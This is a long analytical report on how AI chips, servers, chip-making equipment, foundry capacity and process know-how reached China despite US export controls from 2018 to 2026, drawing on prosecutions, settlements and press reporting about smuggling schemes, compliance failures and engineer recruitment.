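The Commerce Department did not require a licence to ship such servers to Malaysia or Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A smuggler could therefore send them on the first leg without a licence by naming a buyer in either country. In November 2026 the department said it would start requiring licences for both countries, as well as Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States (EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026)).

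### Two estimates

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, forecast in 2023 that chip smuggling to China, then fairly small, could grow much larger. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

The range is so wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Estimates start from the deals that journalists and investigators have found, then add an allowance for those they have missed. Traders may exaggerate to reporters, and the same servers can appear in two stories as they pass between brokers. The allowance for missed deals is mostly judgement, and it can change the total more than any known deal. Court records are a better source for individual deals, though many contain only allegations.

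### A property company in Tampa

In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged Mathew Ho, Brian Raymond, Tony Li and Harry Chen in a case involving hundreds of Nvidia chips and ten supercomputers. The charges included smuggling, conspiracy and money laundering. Li is said to have managed the alleged front company, Janford Realtor, and Ho acted as its agent (Maruccia 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). Raymond, who lived in Alabama, allegedly supplied some of the chips and received $2 million from Janford.

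Prosecutors said that Janford had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes. It was a weaker cover than the fertiliser company that ordered lathes for Khan, since a fertiliser plant might need a lathe. The money also came by wire from China. Anyone selling to Janford had good reason to wonder why an estate agent wanted chips for supercomputers. Prosecutors say Raymond and other sellers were paid in the same way. Raymond's alleged part is clear, but it is harder to tell what the others knew.

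### Operation Gatekeeper

The evidence against Alan Hao Hsu is firmer because he pleaded guilty. Hsu, an American citizen, founded a Texas company called Hao Global in 2014. The company was inactive until October 2024, when he began buying Nvidia chips from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. His office was a vacant suite. The supplier did not need a licence because both companies were in the United States, so the sale was not an export. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence.

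That November he travelled to North Carolina to inspect some of the chips. These went to Singapore and then Hong Kong, with shipping papers that described them only as "Computer Servers". In February 2025 Commerce Department agents stopped another shipment, of 32 chips, in Atlanta.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, the Justice Department's announcement of the Operation Gatekeeper investigation, values the chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. Most of that seems to be attempted exports, since prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. Hao Global paid its supplier $53 million and received just over $50 million from China.

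Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, over separate schemes. Both have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, dates his alleged conspiracy from November 2023, just after BIS tightened the rules. Prosecutors allege that his associates bought chips through people who claimed their customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for SANDKYAN, a company that did not exist. An undercover agent watched them do this in New Jersey on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million in equipment the next day.

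Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing computer company. He allegedly helped a Hong Kong logistics firm find people to inspect the relabelled chips, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. The firm may have wanted inspectors because false labels, which hide goods from customs officers, also make it harder for a buyer to know what he is paying for. Prosecutors say Yuan also discussed what story would get some equipment released after the authorities detained it.

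### The H200 permission in court

Within hours of the Gatekeeper charges, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. Some of the chips in the case were H200s, so a defence lawyer argued that the administration's private discussions about China might help prove his client innocent. In early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they did not.

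The prosecutors' simple legal answer was that nobody had licensed the exports when they took place in 2025. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that a licensing officer could explain this to a jury. Jurors may still be hard to persuade that a chip threatened national security when the president has since agreed to its sale. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that Hoyt withdrew his demand on 15 June and delayed the trial.

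EconoTimes, which looked at five American prosecutions, also mentions a decision that excluded key evidence in one of them. It does not identify the case or the evidence, so it is impossible to say how much the decision hurt the prosecution. Hoyt's order, by contrast, concerned what the prosecutors had to give the defence.

### The Super Micro servers

Malaysian police thought that Khan's associates had deceived the managers of SCOPE, the factory that made his centrifuge parts. In the largest chip case, by contrast, prosecutors allege that some of the people behind the deception worked for the manufacturer.

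Super Micro Computer is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its co-founder and a board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office. They also charged Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker they called a "fixer".

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how the scheme allegedly worked. Liaw and Chang dealt with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers in its name. They also helped the executives prepare false records to persuade Super Micro that the Southeast Asian company was the end user. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to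 the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It does not specify how much of the rest did, though some news reports treat the full $2.5 billion as smuggled. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the buyer was a Thai company and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

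In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff inspected the buyer's servers and counted 2,107. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the staff were looking at non-working replicas. According to EconoTimes, the indictment also alleges that one of the auditors was away at the time, staying with a buyer.

In December the Commerce Department sent its own inspector. The day before the visit, security cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto dummy servers. Prosecutors say Sun then answered the inspector's questions while pretending to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

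The defendants allegedly prepared for inspectors to count the servers and read their serial numbers, which are the obvious ways to check that servers have not moved. Preparing for an inspector who picked a few servers and asked to see them running would have been much harder. But buyers often leave new servers in their boxes for weeks, so an inspector might not have thought it strange that none was switched on.

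Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November 2026. He may have entered the plea earlier, since Tom's Hardware reported the plea while Liaw's trial was still scheduled for 2 November. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced in September 2027.

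Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. His next court date is 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and has not been arrested.

Sun's plea is good evidence that the scheme existed and that somebody staged the inspections. It is weaker evidence about Liaw, because Sun has a strong reason to help prosecutors before his sentencing, much as B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's organiser in Dubai, had reasons to shape what he told the Malaysian police. A jury will presumably want messages or records showing what Liaw knew.

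Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which denies knowing about the scheme and has cut ties with all three men. If the indictment is accurate, the company's compliance staff were deceived. But Super Micro earned $2.5 billion from the orders, and shareholders have sued it, alleging that it hid how much it depended on illicit sales to China.

### Thailand, Malaysia and Taiwan

A seller's routine questions can expose a false buyer. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, an American who claimed to represent a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from a California manufacturer for about $170 million. Six hundred of them contained chips that required a licence for export to China. English signed a form certifying that the servers were not going to China, and later paid $20 million towards the order.

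In January 2024 the manufacturer planned a compliance review, and English asked it to copy two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, on the emails. The manufacturer replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list, according to *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme to Smuggle* (2026), a summary of the criminal complaints by the conservative news site Townhall. Prosecutors charged the three men with conspiracy in March 2026. This manufacturer noticed the problem from a list of email addresses, while Super Micro's auditors allegedly visited a warehouse and were satisfied with what they saw. The difference may be that nobody inside this manufacturer, a California company, was helping the buyer.

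Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, faces similar allegations. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October on a three-count indictment. Prosecutors allege that he told manufacturers his servers were for users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight forwarders send them on to China. The Los Angeles Times could not reach him for comment.

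According to Lui's indictment, a packing list showed 27 servers leaving the Los Angeles area for Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China. If this is true, the official knew where the servers were while the American paperwork still listed them in Malaysia. The official may have seen nothing wrong, because the controls were American and Malaysia had no obvious reason to enforce them.

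On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer and more powerful chip than the H200. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. Taiwanese investigators had also looked into Super Micro. Tom's Hardware reported that they raided some of its offices, but the company said there was no raid and that it had given the police access to employees' computers.

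In December 2025 the United States allowed sales of the H200 to China, but not of the newest chips. Chinese companies that wanted the newest chips still had to rent them or buy them from smugglers, which makes the Keelung case important beyond its size.

### How the cases compare with the estimate

| Case | Alleged scale | Alleged route | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Hundreds of chips and ten supercomputers | Front company in the United States | Four people charged, 2025 |
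| Hsu and Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million, including attempts | Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong | Guilty pleas, 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan, Houston | More than $30 million seized | Relabelled in American warehouses for Hong Kong and China | Not-guilty pleas |
| Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion ordered; at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Guilty plea by Sun; not-guilty plea by Liaw; Chang at large |
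| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million order | Thailand | Three people charged, 2026 |
| Lui and Earthmade, Los Angeles | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Lui charged, 2026 |
| B300 servers, Keelung | 74 of 130 servers | Taiwan | Nine people indicted, 2026 |

In one order, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. Such servers usually hold eight chips, which works out to about $35,000 per chip. At that price, the $510 million in the Super Micro indictment would cover about 14,500 chips, and the full $2.5 billion about 71,000. The true numbers are probably lower, because some of the servers contained newer and more expensive chips.

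The CNAS range covers only 2024. Earthmade received more than $176 million that year from two Malaysian shipping companies, enough for about 5,000 H100s. If half of the Super Micro orders were also placed in 2024 and all of those servers went to China, they would add up to 35,000 more. Together the two cases could account for 40,000 chips, so the bottom of the range looks too low if the allegations are true. Reaching several hundred thousand would require several other unprosecuted schemes on the scale of the Super Micro one. That is possible, since the alleged Super Micro scheme ran for well over a year before anyone was charged.

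The Commerce Department licensed 879,000 chips for China in six months, probably more than smugglers delivered in all of 2024. Even if companies shipped only a fraction of them, official policy may have affected China's supply of H200-class chips more than any of these defendants did.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it or bringing it to China. For instance, it can rent servers in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there over the internet and download the finished AI model. The servers stay at the location listed in the export papers, so an inspector who counted them would find nothing wrong.

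Until recently, Chinese companies could use Nvidia's best processors remotely because earlier US rules did not fully cover overseas data centres and cloud computing, according to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), a Reuters report. The rules controlled where chips went and who bought them, but did much less to control who used them from a distance.

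A data centre's owner can end a rental contract, governments can order it to, and the user has to trust a foreign company with valuable data. A smuggled server has none of these problems once it arrives, which may help explain why some buyers paid smugglers while renting was still legal.

Chinese-owned companies in the United States are another legally unclear route. A sale to a company in California is not an export, even if the company's owner is in China. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned American companies had bought advanced Nvidia chips and leased or sold them to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Whether a deal broke the law depends on when the chips left the United States, where they went and who ended up with them. Hsu also bought his chips inside the United States,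 and he broke the law only when he shipped them abroad.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell renting chips from smuggling them, as the investigation of Megaspeed shows. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, signed contracts for $13.3 billion worth of Nvidia hardware subject to the controls on China. At Lui's price, that would buy as many as 380,000 H100s, more than in all the prosecuted cases combined. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled any of the hardware. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

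Megaspeed's chips could have gone to China, which would have been illegal without a licence, or stayed in Southeast Asia and been used by Chinese customers, which may have been allowed. An inspector can rule out the first possibility by finding the servers in Southeast Asia. The inspector would need the company's customer records to rule out the second, and those might name only another intermediary.

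### Nvidia's reply

When prosecutors announced the Tampa case in November 2025, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told reporters that data centres were so large and complex that building one with smuggled parts was very difficult and risky, and that "we do not provide any support or repairs for restricted products". A few weeks later, after the Gatekeeper charges, an Nvidia spokesperson promised to work with the government and customers to prevent "second-hand smuggling", as Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported.

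Nvidia's refusal to support smuggled chips probably makes them less useful without deterring many buyers. AI servers break down, and a company that runs thousands of them would rather send a faulty one back to the manufacturer than throw it away or pay someone else to repair it. But the buyer can order spares, and it has already accepted higher prices and the risk of losing a shipment. If the Super Micro allegations are true, Chinese buyers took $510 million worth of servers in three weeks knowing that they could not get support from Nvidia.

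By December 2026 Nvidia was less confident. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything or sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them. He blamed the length of the supply chain and said smuggling happened at the level of "our customers' customers' customer".

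This fairly describes the Super Micro case, where Nvidia's customer was the server maker. It fits Megaspeed less well, because that company was one of Nvidia's own cloud partners. Huang said Nvidia had tried to inspect Megaspeed's shipments, many of which were still in boxes, and had been stopped from seeing some of them. He told the senators that Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

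Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He was not a disinterested source, since he had had a relationship with one of its executives and had not told Nvidia's board. Nvidia also cannot open all the boxes, so it would struggle to find proof either way. The Justice Department has more power to find it, and has sent Nvidia subpoenas. A person familiar with the inquiry told reporters that Nvidia was a witness, not a target.

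The hearings also left unclear who at Nvidia had been responsible for asking such questions. Lawmakers said Huang told them that Teter was in charge of complying with export controls, but that Teter told them he was not.

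## How chip-making equipment, foundry capacity and process know-how leak, 2018 to 2026

A smuggled server gives its buyer chips but no way to make more. To make its own, a Chinese company needs either a foundry that will accept its order, or machines and people who know how to run them. Foundry capacity, equipment and know-how have all leaked since 2018, often without smuggling. The cases include an ordinary-looking order to a foundry, a company's misreading of the law and a large number of job offers.

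American controls on chip-making are older than those on AI chips. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. ASML says it has never sold one to a customer there, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). In 2019 BIS put Huawei, a Chinese electronics company that designs AI chips, on the Entity List, a list of organisations that can receive American goods only under licence. BIS added SMIC, China's leading foundry, in December 2020.

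### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

TSMC made the first version of Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip, but American rules later stopped it from making chips for Huawei. The rules apply to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, because it uses American equipment. According to TechSpot, two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei then gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC. Sophgo has denied any connection with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

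If the sources are right, the only false thing about the order was whose design it was. TSMC made what its customer ordered, and a customs officer who opened a box would have found the dies listed on the invoice. Nobody had to relabel a shipment or invent a data centre.

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* says that in October 2024 it told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made with its 7-nanometre process or a more advanced one, according to Claims Journal (2025). (A smaller number means a newer process with finer patterns.) Verdict reported that the United States blacklisted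 Sophgo in January 2025.

TSMC argues that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips (Bloomberg Law, *TSMC Warns of Limits*, 2025). That is generally true of a foundry, since it sells to a designer who may sell to anyone. But in this case TSMC had a clue in the design files, because the die closely resembled one it had made for Huawei a few years earlier. A foundry handles many designs, though, and customers would not like it to compare theirs with a competitor's, so it is possible that nobody at TSMC ever compared the two.

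Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies matching the Sophgo design, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. The Cipher Brief cites congressional testimony that gave a figure of about two million dies. Heim's figure is for dies produced, some of which may not have reached Huawei.

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay more than $1 billion to settle the American investigation. The rules cap fines at twice the value of the sales, so a $1 billion fine would require sales of at least $500 million, or roughly $170 to $250 per die. No settlement has been announced since. The largest comparable penalty at the time was the $300 million that Seagate, a hard disk maker, paid in 2023 for sending Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives, so that penalty was a little over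 a quarter of the drives' value.

Huawei gained a stockpile of two to three million dies. Its newer Ascend 910C combines two dies, so the stockpile could make 1 to 1.5 million processors, minus those spoiled in packaging. Even the lower figure is more than the several hundred thousand smuggled chips at the top of the CNAS range for 2024, although an Ascend is weaker than the best chips smugglers were bringing in.

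Huawei was still using foreign parts a year after TSMC cut off Sophgo. In October 2025 TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, along with an older type of memory from Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). This suggests that Huawei did not yet have enough good Chinese dies and memory to replace the foreign ones, although a company with a large stock of TSMC dies would use them in any case.

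Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies will eventually run out, and Huawei did not learn from them how to make more. New dies have to come from SMIC, which can also make 7-nanometre chips. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders cannot say with confidence how many working dies it gets from a wafer, or how soon it could replace what TSMC supplied.

### Ion implanters by way of South Korea

SMIC depends on foreign equipment to make its chips. Between 2016 and 2020 it paid about $1.4 billion for 180 machines from Applied Materials, a Californian company and one of the world's largest makers of chip-making equipment. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes what happened when those sales began to require a licence.

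The machines in the case were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts electricity. Applied Materials built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them straight to customers. In spring 2020 it expected new restrictions on some Chinese customers and began planning what it called a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would partly build an implanter, then send it to a subsidiary in South Korea with nearly all the remaining parts. The subsidiary would finish and test it, then ship it to SMIC.

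On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials by letter that many exports to SMIC now needed a licence. The next day a manager told employees they needed to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. The company applied for licences to keep shipping from Massachusetts, but enlarged its Korean site while it waited. It completed the first Korean shipment in March 2021, three months after SMIC went on the Entity List. By June 2022 it had sent SMIC the modules of 54 implanters through South Korea, worth about $118 million. BIS also charged it over two attempted shipments, which brought the total value of the shipments to $126 million.

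Staff in Applied Materials' Global Trade Group, which advised executives on the export rules, justified this by their belief that enough work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the goods into Korean ones. They focused on the hours of labour done there. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block when an order met the conditions on their checklist. But substantial transformation is a test from customs law, and the export rules do not mention it. BIS held that an implanter for SMIC that was begun in the United States and finished with parts from the United States was still an American product when it left South Korea.

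Applied Materials admitted the conduct and BIS accepted that this was a misunderstanding, but it is hard to see as an innocent mistake. The company set up the Korean process for a single customer and kept shipping to everyone else from Massachusetts. It also had strong reasons to prefer a reading of the rules that allowed the sales, because it stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. One manager warned that competitors were already "knocking on their door".

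The settlement, which the Commerce Department announced in February 2026, cost Applied Materials $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum. The company must also carry out two audits, and could lose its export privileges for three years if it does not comply. BIS said the compliance staff and senior managers responsible no longer work there. Reuters had reported a criminal investigation in 2023, but the company said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their inquiries without action (Novruz 2026, *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*).

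The penalty is severe by the standards of export control, but it equals about one percent of the company's revenue in fiscal year 2022 and came nearly four years after the last shipment. In the meantime SMIC had the implanters, which it had described to Applied Materials as the bottleneck in expanding its Beijing subsidiary, and the order does not require SMIC to return them.

The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly reached China through a false end user. Applied Materials, by contrast, knew that SMIC would use its machines, so an inspector who asked for the customer's name would have got the right answer. BIS needed someone who understood both the production process and the export rules to review the sales early enough to stop them.

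### Ordinary parts from Chinese distributors

A fab also needs thousands of less specialised items. Exyte, a German company that designs and builds fabs, had a Shanghai subsidiary working on a fab for SMIC in Beijing. Between March 2021 and March 2022, the subsidiary arranged for Chinese distributors to supply the site with 884 items worth about $2.85 million, including 450 flowmeters and 352 pressure transmitters, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*.

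None of the items was on the American control list. They needed a licence only because they were subject to American export rules and SMIC Beijing was on the Entity List. They were already in China, so customs officers would have had no chance to check them on the way to the fab. Exyte's staff knew who the user was but did not realise that a sale between two companies in China could need an American licence.

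Exyte itself reported the sales to BIS, admitted 13 violations and agreed to pay $1.5 million, about half the value of the goods. A BIS official signed the settlement on 12 December 2025, although *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, an article by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, dates it to January 2026.

The flowmeters probably made little difference to SMIC, which could have found others. To comply with a ban on a company rather than a product, a distributor in China has to know that an instrument is subject to American rules, that the buyer is on an American list and that the rules apply to a local delivery. BIS learned of these sales because Exyte disclosed them, and a distributor with no business in the United States might not have done so.

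Design software is another controlled product that a fab's customers need. Morrison Foerster also describes a July 2025 settlement in which an American supplier of such software paid a $95 million penalty and forfeited $45 million for exports to a Chinese organisation on the Entity List.

### Why a fab still needs the supplier

When a chip-making machine arrives, engineers have to join its modules, connect it to gas, vacuum and power, and adjust it until its results match those of the machines beside it. They then run test wafers, often for weeks, before the fab uses it to make products. After that, its parts wear out and its settings drift, and a small drift can ruin wafers that have already been through hundreds of other steps.

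SMIC's implanters were complete only once their parts had been put together at its fab. The modules from Massachusetts and South Korea could not operate safely without an outer enclosure and an automated unit called a factory interface, both of which came separately from Singapore. American export rules did not cover the Singapore parts, which were made abroad. A licence refusal could therefore have kept an implanter from working even if all its foreign parts had reached China, but only while SMIC had no other source of the American modules.

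The law also restricts servicing. If BIS activated the suspended ban on Applied Materials, others could not install, maintain, repair, modify or test controlled American goods that the company owned or possessed. A broader rule from October 2022 barred Americans from supporting fabs in China that make advanced chips, even when the machine or part was not American.

A fab can keep running for some time after its suppliers withdraw service, because its own engineers learn to do routine repairs and can take parts from one machine to keep another going. Yield and the hours each machine can run would probably fall first. Simple machines would last longest, while a lithography machine would be much harder to maintain. BIS notes that many of the 180 machines SMIC bought before 2021 are still running. This does not prove that SMIC can manage without help, because Applied Materials continued to supply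 it after the listing, under licences or with goods that Applied considered outside the rules.

SMIC's safest option would be to buy Chinese machines, and it can now get many types of them. Lithography machines have been the hardest to replace. Without EUV, SMIC relies on older machines that use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these use immersion lithography, in which a film of water between the lens and the wafer lets the machine print finer patterns. They can print 28-nanometre features in one exposure. A fab can reach 7 nanometres by printing a layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of error.

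In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, said the first were due that year at SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. It contrasted the news with a month-old forecast from the AI Futures Project that China would not reach commercial scale until the mid-2030s. ASML's shares fell by more than 7 percent in a day.

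The forecast may still prove right, since "mass production" was an overstatement. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, described a move towards limited commercial deployment. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put Chinese output at about five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. A Chinese supplier will probably expand production, but it will first have to show that its machines work reliably in a busy fab.

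James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that equipment is the basic constraint on China's production of AI chips, and that enforcing the controls on it matters most. The SMIC cases are consistent with this, because SMIC gained the implanters, instruments and earlier machines it needed to expand but still had no EUV machine and very few Chinese substitutes for DUV machines.

### Secrets and job offers

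The machines are of little use without a process recipe and people who can follow it. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the transfer of Samsung's process for making advanced memory chips to CXMT. They alleged that one engineer had copied hundreds of process steps into a notebook by hand, which is much harder for a company to detect than a download or a memory stick. They also say the information helped CXMT begin making that class of memory in 2023.

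If they are right, CXMT saved itself years of experiments, because a list of steps tells engineers which temperature or gas to use and in what order. Its engineers still have to make the recipe work on their own machines, which may differ from Samsung's. CXMT also needs equipment, which may be why it is among the first customers for the Chinese DUV machines.

Chip-making secrets can also leak to companies outside China. In August 2025 prosecutors in Taiwan charged three former TSMC employees with taking secrets of its 2-nanometre process, which was then about to enter mass production. One of them had moved to the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. Prosecutors alleged that he wanted the information to help his new employer improve its machines and win orders from TSMC. If so, the intended beneficiary was a TSMC supplier from an allied country with no obvious wish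 to help SMIC, but sharing secrets with more companies still creates more places from which they can leak.

In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment in a case over a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. The defendant filed for bankruptcy but continued to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support, Reuters reported from court documents. Dutch prosecutors had won a conviction against Khan, but it was overturned on appeal. ASML won its case, but it too failed to recover what it said it had lost.

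Recruitment is harder to stop because much of it is legal. In 2019 China began an intensive campaign to hire semiconductor experts working abroad. It offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Two Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

One recruit was Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology. His team at a research institute in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The filings show what an experienced person can contribute in a short time without taking any documents, though they are not evidence that anyone took secrets.

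ASML says it cannot control where former employees work, although their contracts still bind them to confidentiality. European privacy law also limits how closely the company can track them. Even if it found a former engineer in a Chinese laboratory, it would have to show that he was using a particular secret rather than just his general skill. An engineer who knows that an approach failed in the Netherlands can save a new team a year by advising against it, and that advice would leave little evidence for a court to examine. Reuters could not find out whether anyone had taken legal action against the former ASML staff in China's lithography programme.

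### The prototype in Shenzhen

The most ambitious use of these people is an EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines and finished it in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese authorities and Huawei did not respond to Reuters, so the account comes from these two anonymous sources and a few others who confirmed parts of it.

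In ASML's machines, lasers strike droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn them into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. The plasma gives off extreme-ultraviolet light, and a set of mirrors directs it onto the wafer. The mirrors have to be extraordinarily smooth, and each takes months to make. The German company Carl Zeiss supplies ASML's optical systems, and the Chinese engineers have struggled to get anything equivalent. An institute in Changchun got the light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still need a lot of work.

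ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tons. The engineers failed to match that size, so they built a prototype that fills almost an entire factory floor to get more power. This suggests they understand how the machine works better than they can reproduce its parts.

The team obtained some parts second-hand. It salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others that ASML's suppliers had made, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. Reuters' sources said the prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, two Japanese makers of lithography machines. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. Banks regularly auction old equipment, and Reuters found older ASML machines in online auctions in China as recently as October 2025.

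Because ASML never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, most of the salvaged parts presumably came from DUV machines. Those could supply mechanical and electronic components, but not EUV mirrors or an EUV light source. But some genuine EUV parts seem to have reached China. Around 100 recent graduates are taking apart and reassembling components from both kinds of machine. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component gets a bonus. The same work could teach China to make spare parts for the DUV machines its fabs already have, which might matter sooner than the EUV prototype.

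The laboratory hides the identities of the people who work there. One veteran ASML engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, then recognised former colleagues who were also using false names. Reuters' sources said the reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Many of them had recently retired, so they knew a great deal and had few professional ties to lose.

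Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. Its teams work in isolation, without knowing what the others are doing. Khan's network also divided its work among firms, mainly so that suppliers would not realise they were making centrifuge parts. Secrecy may hinder Huawei more than it did Khan's network, because the parts of a lithography machine have to work together very precisely and engineers who cannot talk to one another will find faults more slowly.

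### From a prototype to volume production

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and spent billions of euros before chips made with its EUV machines reached the market in 2019. The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen machine by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Meeting the 2030 date would mean going from prototype to chip in five years, compared with 18 for ASML.

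China should be faster than ASML was, because it knows the method works and has hired people who have already done it. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters there was "no doubt this is technically feasible" and that the only question was when. He would count it as real progress if the light source had enough power, ran reliably and did not produce too much contamination. But making a first working chip is much easier than running a production line, since a machine could print one good chip after months of adjustment and still be useless to a fab that needs thousands of good wafers a month.

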